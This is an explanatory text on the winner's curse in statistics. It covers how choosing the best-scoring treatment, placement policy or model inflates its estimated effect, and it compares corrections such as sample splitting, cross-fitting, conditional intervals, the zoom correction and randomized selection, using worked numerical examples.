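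In the simple example with 43 places, the predicted employment rate under the optimizer's assignment is 54 percent, but the true rate is 34 percent. About 23 refugees are already in their recommended places, and their employment rate averages 20 points below the predicted rate. Each of them counts 43 times, so together they represent about 1,000 refugees and lower the estimate from 54 to 34 percent. Unlike a second model's predictions, the observed outcomes don't share the first model's errors.

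Bansak and colleagues also use a version called AIPW-local, which replaces the general probability for a place with the share of refugees recommended for that place who had actually gone there. They also repeated the analysis after pooling places that received less than 1 percent of refugees. The actual employment rate was 33.7 percent. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

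| Method | Separate places | Small places pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Augmented IPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| AIPW-local | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |

The model's predictions aren't consistently higher than the outcome-based estimates. The same was true when the researchers used data for all of 2016 and a different kind of model. Across several versions of that analysis, the outcome-based estimates ranged from 1.6 to 19.7 points, and the model's predictions ranged from 6.5 to 8.4.

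Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models' predictions may have been too conservative. Regularization can move predictions towards the average, so a model might correctly identify a good placement but underestimate its benefit. In the two-town example, by contrast, the penalty creates a predicted difference between the towns where no real one exists. Regularization can therefore make a predicted gain too high or too low, depending on which effects it shrinks. The newer analysis used Bayesian models, whose predictions need no further correction for selection if the prior is right.

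The outcome-based results are good evidence that the placements would have increased employment, since every estimate is positive and most of the intervals exclude zero. They are much weaker evidence that the original estimate had no selection bias. The AIPW-local interval for separate places includes true gains from 12 points below the model's prediction to 7 points above it. The methods also use many of the same outcomes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

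The intervals may also be too narrow, because the variance formulas treat each person's placement as independent even though families were placed together. AIPW-local corrects the model's predictions for a place using the outcomes of refugees who were recommended for that place and actually went there. A small place may have no such refugees, which leaves its predictions uncorrected.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. The data support a weaker conclusion, that there was probably a real gain but its size is too uncertain to show whether the model overestimated it. Bastani and colleagues point to newer methods that don't rely on the highest predicted gain. Some search for a policy whose improvement can be statistically guaranteed, and others limit how complex the policy can be.

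## Randomized experiments: estimating the effect of the treatment that came first

Nobody can observe how a resettled refugee would have fared in another city. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign treatments by chance, so they can compare outcomes directly without a model to predict the ones they can't observe. But if they choose the treatment with the best result and report that result as its effect, they will still tend to overestimate the effect.

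Suppose a health agency tests ten reminder messages by sending each one to 2,100 randomly chosen people and counting how many get vaccinated. Unknown to the agency, all ten messages have a true vaccination rate of 30 percent. The measured rate for each message has a standard error of 1 percentage point. On average, the highest of the ten measured rates is 31.5 percent, so the agency expects 1.5 points more than it will get.

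The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The winner's interval lies entirely above the true rate if any message scores more than 31.96 percent, and each message has a 2.5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that none of the ten does is $0.975^{10}=0.776$, so the interval contains the winner's true rate in only 78 percent of trials. With twenty equally good messages, the figure is 60 percent.

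### Valid on average, or valid for the winner observed

With only two messages, the usual interval contains the winner's true rate in exactly 95 percent of trials, however far apart the true rates are. But this percentage can differ greatly depending on which message wins. If one message's true rate is 2 points higher, that message wins 92 percent of trials, and the interval contains its true rate in 96 percent of those. When the worse message wins, the interval contains its true rate only 80 percent of the time.

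An interval is valid on average if it contains the winner's true effect in at least 95 percent of all trials. It is valid for the observed winner if, for each treatment, it contains that treatment's true effect in at least 95 percent of the trials the treatment wins. The second guarantee implies the first.

Neufeld and colleagues prefer the second, stronger guarantee. If an interval is valid only on average, an agency that adopts the wrong message is also likely to be overconfident about that message's effect. They concede that the stronger guarantee can require intervals too wide to be useful.

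### Choosing on one part of the data and estimating on the rest

In sample splitting, the agency picks the winning message using half of the recipients and estimates its rate from the other half. As in double Q-learning, the errors in the two halves are independent, so the usual confidence interval is valid for whichever message wins. The estimate is a simple average of outcomes, so it isn't affected by the penalty that distorted both models' predictions in the refugee example.

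The table shows the cost for two messages whose true rates differ by 2 points.

| Share of recipients used to choose | Chance of choosing the worse message | Interval around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no correction | 7.9% | ±1.96 points |
| 80% | 10.3% | ±4.38 points |
| 50% | 15.9% | ±2.77 points |
| 20% | 26.4% | ±2.19 points |

An even split doubles the chance of a wrong choice and makes the interval 41 percent wider. The agency must also adopt the message that did best in the part used for choosing, because the guarantee doesn't hold if it adopts the message that did best among all recipients.

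Splitting requires individual records, but an agency that has only the ten measured rates can get the same result by adding noise. Neufeld and colleagues call this data thinning. For each message, the agency draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the rate's standard error. It adds the number to the measured rate when choosing and subtracts it when estimating. For example, if the draw is 0.6, a rate of 32 becomes 32.6 for choosing and 31.4 for estimating. If the measurement error is normal, the two figures are independent, and each is as noisy as a rate measured on half of the recipients.

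The agency can try to recover the lost precision by cross-fitting. It chooses a message on the first half and estimates its rate on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. If the two messages are equally good, the average is unbiased over all trials. But the two estimates aren't independent, because a lucky result in one half affects both the choice made there and the estimate taken from it. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that this makes the variance of the average 32 percent larger than the usual formula gives. With equally good messages, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true rate only about 92 percent of the time.

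When both halves choose the same message, the cross-fitted estimate is that message's rate over all recipients, so cross-fitting corrects nothing. In the example with two equally good messages, the estimate is 0.80 points too high on average when the halves agree. When they disagree, the procedure averages each message's rate in the half where it lost, and the result is 0.80 points too low on average. Cross-fitting removes the bias over all trials only because these errors cancel, so it isn't valid for the particular winner observed.

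### Calculating what winning implies

Another approach uses all the data to choose, then calculates how the winner's estimate would be distributed given that it won. Suppose the winning message scored $x$ and the runner-up scored $l$. Given that result for the runner-up, the message could only have won by scoring above $l$. Its estimate therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below $l$ removed. If the true rate is $\mu$ and the standard error is $\sigma$, the chance of a score above $x$ is

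$$\frac{1-\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\right)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw is below $z$. The 95 percent interval consists of every $\mu$ for which this chance is between 0.025 and 0.975. The value of $\mu$ that makes it 0.5 can serve as the corrected estimate.

The table applies this to a winner that scored 32 percent with a standard error of 1 point. The usual interval is 30.0 to 34.0 percent.

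| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 29.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 to 34.0 |
| 31.5 | 30.9 | 24.5 to 33.8 |
| 31.9 | 25.2 | −4.9 to 33.0 |

The correction makes almost no difference if the runner-up is 3 points behind, but if it is 0.1 points behind, the interval extends to impossible negative rates. It extends that far because a narrow win does little to rule out low true rates. A message with a very low true rate would almost never score above 31.9, but if it did, it would probably do so only narrowly.

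These intervals are valid for the winner observed, and the choice uses all the data. But Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average. The calculation also requires an exact selection rule to condition on, and there is none if the agency picked a message after looking through some charts and discussing them.

Data carving, which Neufeld and colleagues also review, is one way to limit the width of the confidence intervals. The agency chooses on part of the data but estimates from all of it, conditioning on that choice. This gives more precise results than sample splitting, but the calculations can be difficult and little ready-made software exists.

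Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey proposed a hybrid method in 2024. It first constructs intervals wide enough to contain all the treatments' true effects at once with, for example, 99.5 percent probability. It then does the conditional calculation but keeps the answer within the winner's wide interval. With ten messages, the result can't extend more than about 3.5 standard errors from the estimate, so the lower end for a winner at 32 percent is never below 28.5 percent. The hybrid is valid on average but not exactly valid for the winner observed.

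### Why a Bayesian analysis can correct twice

The conditional calculation treats the true rates as fixed and unknown. Combining it with a prior for those rates can overcorrect.

Suppose the messages' true rates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the analyst knows this. The winner scored 32 percent and the runner-up 31.5 percent. Ordinary shrinkage moves the winner's estimate halfway to the prior mean, to 31 percent. As in Dawid's puzzle, this estimate needs no further correction for selection.

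If the analyst instead combines the same prior with the conditional distribution from the previous section, the estimate falls to 30.0, and the winner's good result has almost no effect on it.

The mistake is in the prior. Let $\pi(\mu)$ be the prior density of the true rate, $f(x\mid\mu)$ the density of the measured rate, and $w(\mu)$ the chance that a message with true rate $\mu$ scores above the runner-up. Conditioning on the win replaces $f(x\mid\mu)$ with $f(x\mid\mu)/w(\mu)$. But good messages win more often, so the true rates of winners are not distributed according to $\pi(\mu)$. Their density is proportional to $\pi(\mu)\,w(\mu)$. Using both adjustments gives

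$$\pi(\mu)\,w(\mu)\times\frac{f(x\mid\mu)}{w(\mu)}=\pi(\mu)\,f(x\mid\mu),$$

which is the ordinary Bayesian calculation. The analyst should therefore make both adjustments or neither. Making only the second one penalizes the message for having won without allowing for the fact that better messages are more likely to win.

The second adjustment alone would be right if the agency repeated the trial until a particular message won, like the students who retake a test until they pass. But the agency runs one trial of the ten messages and adopts the winner, so the estimate of 30.0 is too low.

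### Intervals that depend on how close the rivals are

A simple way to allow for selection is to widen the intervals until all ten contain the true rates at once with 95 percent probability. The winner's interval is then valid on average, whichever message wins. With ten independent estimates, each interval must extend 2.80 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. This seems wider than necessary if most of the messages never had a realistic chance of winning.

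Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed the zoom correction to avoid this waste. It works as follows:

1. Take any possible list of true rates and put a range of scores around each one. All ranges extend the same distance $r$ either way, except that a message far below the best gets a wider range, extending half of its distance from the best.
2. Make $r$ as small as possible while keeping a 95 percent chance that every score falls within its range. Scores almost never fall outside the very wide ranges, so $r$ can be smaller if many messages are far behind.
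3. Keep every list of true rates whose ranges contain all the observed scores. The interval for the winner runs from its lowest to its highest true rate on these lists.

There are infinitely many lists, but Zrnic and Fithian found that it is enough to check one for each possible true rate $t$ of the winner. In that list, the true rate of a rival with score $X_j$ is the lower of $t$ and $\tfrac23X_j+\tfrac13t$. If this list fails, so does every other list with the same $t$.

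In the example with ten messages, suppose the winner scored 32 and the other nine all scored 31.5. The zoom interval is 29.2 to 34.8, while the conditional interval is 24.5 to 33.8. If the other nine all scored 29 instead, the zoom interval stays the same, but the conditional interval narrows to 30.0 to 34.0. With every standard error kept at 1 point, the zoom interval becomes nearly as narrow as the usual one only when the rivals are about 12 points behind. Rivals therefore widen the zoom interval even when they are several standard errors behind. The zoom method helps most when a few treatments are close to first place and the rest are far behind. With one close rival and eight very distant ones, the zoom interval extends 2.24 points either side of the winner's score.

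The zoom correction has no settings to choose and doesn't require normal or independent errors, as long as the researchers can bound the probability of large errors in each estimate. But it guarantees validity only on average over possible winners.

### Comparing the corrections

Berman and colleagues compared nine corrections and the uncorrected estimate in simulated experiments with two treatments. Each experiment had 20 to 100 participants, and the true difference between the treatments ranged from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each setting.

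The winner's curse relative to the chosen treatment, or selection bias, is the chosen treatment's estimated effect minus its true effect. The winner's curse relative to the best treatment is the same estimate minus the best treatment's true effect. The first exceeds the second by the regret, which is the loss from not choosing the best treatment.

As expected, the uncorrected estimate was most biased with near ties, small samples and noisy outcomes. For two equally good treatments with $n$ participants each and outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias is

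$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

The bias is 0.18 standard deviations with ten people per treatment and 0.08 with fifty. In simulations, either sample splitting or cross-fitting brought it close to zero. The table shows results for fifty people per treatment when one treatment is better.

| True difference (in standard deviations) | Bias of the uncorrected estimate | Chance of choosing the worse treatment, using all the data | The same, using half the data |
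|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | below 0.001 | below 0.01% | 0.2% |

When one treatment is clearly better, it comes first in almost every trial, whether chance raises or lowers its result. Selecting the winner therefore excludes few of its results, and the rest average close to its true effect. At a difference of 0.8, splitting the sample would remove a negligible bias but increase the standard error from 0.14 to 0.20.

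Berman and colleagues recommend no correction when the difference is at least 0.8 standard deviations, and cross-fitting to remove the selection bias for smaller differences. This threshold depends on the sizes of their experiments, because whether the bias is negligible depends on the difference relative to its standard error. With ten people per treatment, the bias is still 0.036 at a difference of 0.8, while with a thousand per treatment it is already negligible at a difference of 0.2.

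The best correction also depends on whether the researchers want to estimate the effect of the treatment they chose or of the best treatment. At a difference of 0.2, the uncorrected estimate is on average 0.048 too high for the chosen treatment but only 0.017 too high for the best one. Sample splitting is right on average for the chosen treatment but 0.048 too low for the best one, so on average it estimates the best treatment's effect less accurately than the uncorrected method does.

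Removing bias can also make the typical error larger. For two treatments, the uncorrected estimate has a root-mean-square error of one standard error, however far apart the treatments are, and sample splitting raises it to 1.41. With ten equally good treatments, the uncorrected estimate's error is 1.65 standard errors, so splitting is more accurate. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting did much better on bias than on squared error. A noisier estimate can be a particular problem for a company that will replace an existing design only if it's confident that the new one is better.

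The bootstrap can correct too little, as in the clinic example. When two treatments are equally good, the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data, removes only about 71 percent of the bias on average. Modified versions can do better, but Berman and colleagues found that those versions' results depended heavily on settings, and there is little guidance on how to choose them.

The researchers also simulated website tests based on data from Optimizely, a platform for comparing versions of web pages. They assumed that 82 percent of versions had no effect and that each test had 5,700 visitors. Cross-fitting had the lowest bias when there were few versions, but shrinkage and bootstrap corrections became more competitive as the number of versions grew. Choosing the version with the highest uncorrected result always led to the lowest regret, so a company can use all the data to choose a version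 even if it corrects the estimate afterwards.

### Several winners at once

Researchers often want to follow up on several promising treatments. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that is valid for the particular set of winners observed. The method adds a little randomness to the choice of winners, which avoids the extremely wide conditional intervals.

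Suppose the agency wants three of its ten messages. There are 120 possible sets, and it adds up the scores in each one. It then picks a set at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{total score}}{\tau\,s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the total scores across the 120 sets. The agency controls the randomness through $\tau$. If it accepts an average loss in total score of at most $q$ standard deviations, it can set $\tau=q/\ln 120$. With $q=1$, a set whose total is one standard deviation below the best is 120 times less likely to be chosen. A set half a standard deviation below is 11 times less likely.

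The agency then calculates the distribution of each winner's score given that this set was chosen. It weights each possible score by the known probability of choosing the same set, instead of cutting off all scores below the nearest rival's. A slightly lower score would have made the choice only slightly less likely, so a narrow win no longer produces an extremely wide interval.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the method by selecting three winners from four kinds of data. The table shows how much longer the conventional conditional intervals were than the new ones. The separation is the standardized difference between the third and fourth best true values, which was 0.3 in the weak case and 2.0 in the strong case.

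| Data | Extra length, weak separation | Extra length, strong separation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal measurements | 452.5% | 98.9% |
| Success rates of treatments | 70.3% | 18.5% |
| Players ranked by paired contests | 101.5% | 29.6% |
| Importance of features in a prediction | 254.0% | 133.5% |

The new intervals were also no longer than the zoom intervals, even though the zoom intervals guarantee validity only on average. In a separate example, the zoom intervals had lower coverage than stated for the winners actually selected. Sample splitting gave intervals about as long as the new method's, but its choices agreed much less with the full-data ranking.

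That last comparison measures how far the chosen set's observed scores fell below the highest observed scores. It doesn't directly measure the loss in true effects, which is what the agency cares about. The method also can't correct the estimate for a winner the agency has already chosen in the ordinary way, because the calculation depends on the random choice. Two agencies with identical data may choose different messages, which could be hard to explain to the public.

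### Models scored on the same validation set

Developers face the same problem when they score several models on one validation set and report the best score. Suppose they test ten models on the same 1,000 questions, and each model has a true accuracy of 80 percent. If the models' mistakes are independent, the highest score is about 1.9 percentage points too high on average. The bias is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same questions, because their scores then tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between the models' results on a question is 0.75, the bias is about 1 percentage point.

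de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, study how this bias builds up as the developers add questions. They count the total number of correct answers instead of the percentage. For equally good models, the expected excess in the winner's total grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of questions. The first fraction $\alpha$ of the questions therefore produces a fraction $\sqrt\alpha$ of the total excess, at least when $n$ is large.

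In the example with independent mistakes, the winner has an excess of about 9.7 correct answers after 250 questions and 19.5 after 1,000, so the first quarter of the questions produces half of the excess. When the scores are normally distributed, the 26th question adds less than a tenth as much to the excess as the first. But the excess falls from 3.9% of all questions to 1.9%, so a larger validation set makes the reported accuracy more reliable.

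The paper also proves that the winner's score exceeds the best model's true score by the most, on average, when all the models are equally good. If one model is better, it tends to pull ahead, and later questions are less likely to change which model leads.

Developers can't reduce the bias by discarding the early questions, even though those contribute the most to it. The questions are random draws, so any other 250 would have contributed just as much if they had come first. Discarding 250 questions would shrink the validation set and increase the bias in the reported percentage. To get an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy, developers have to test it on questions that weren't used to choose it.
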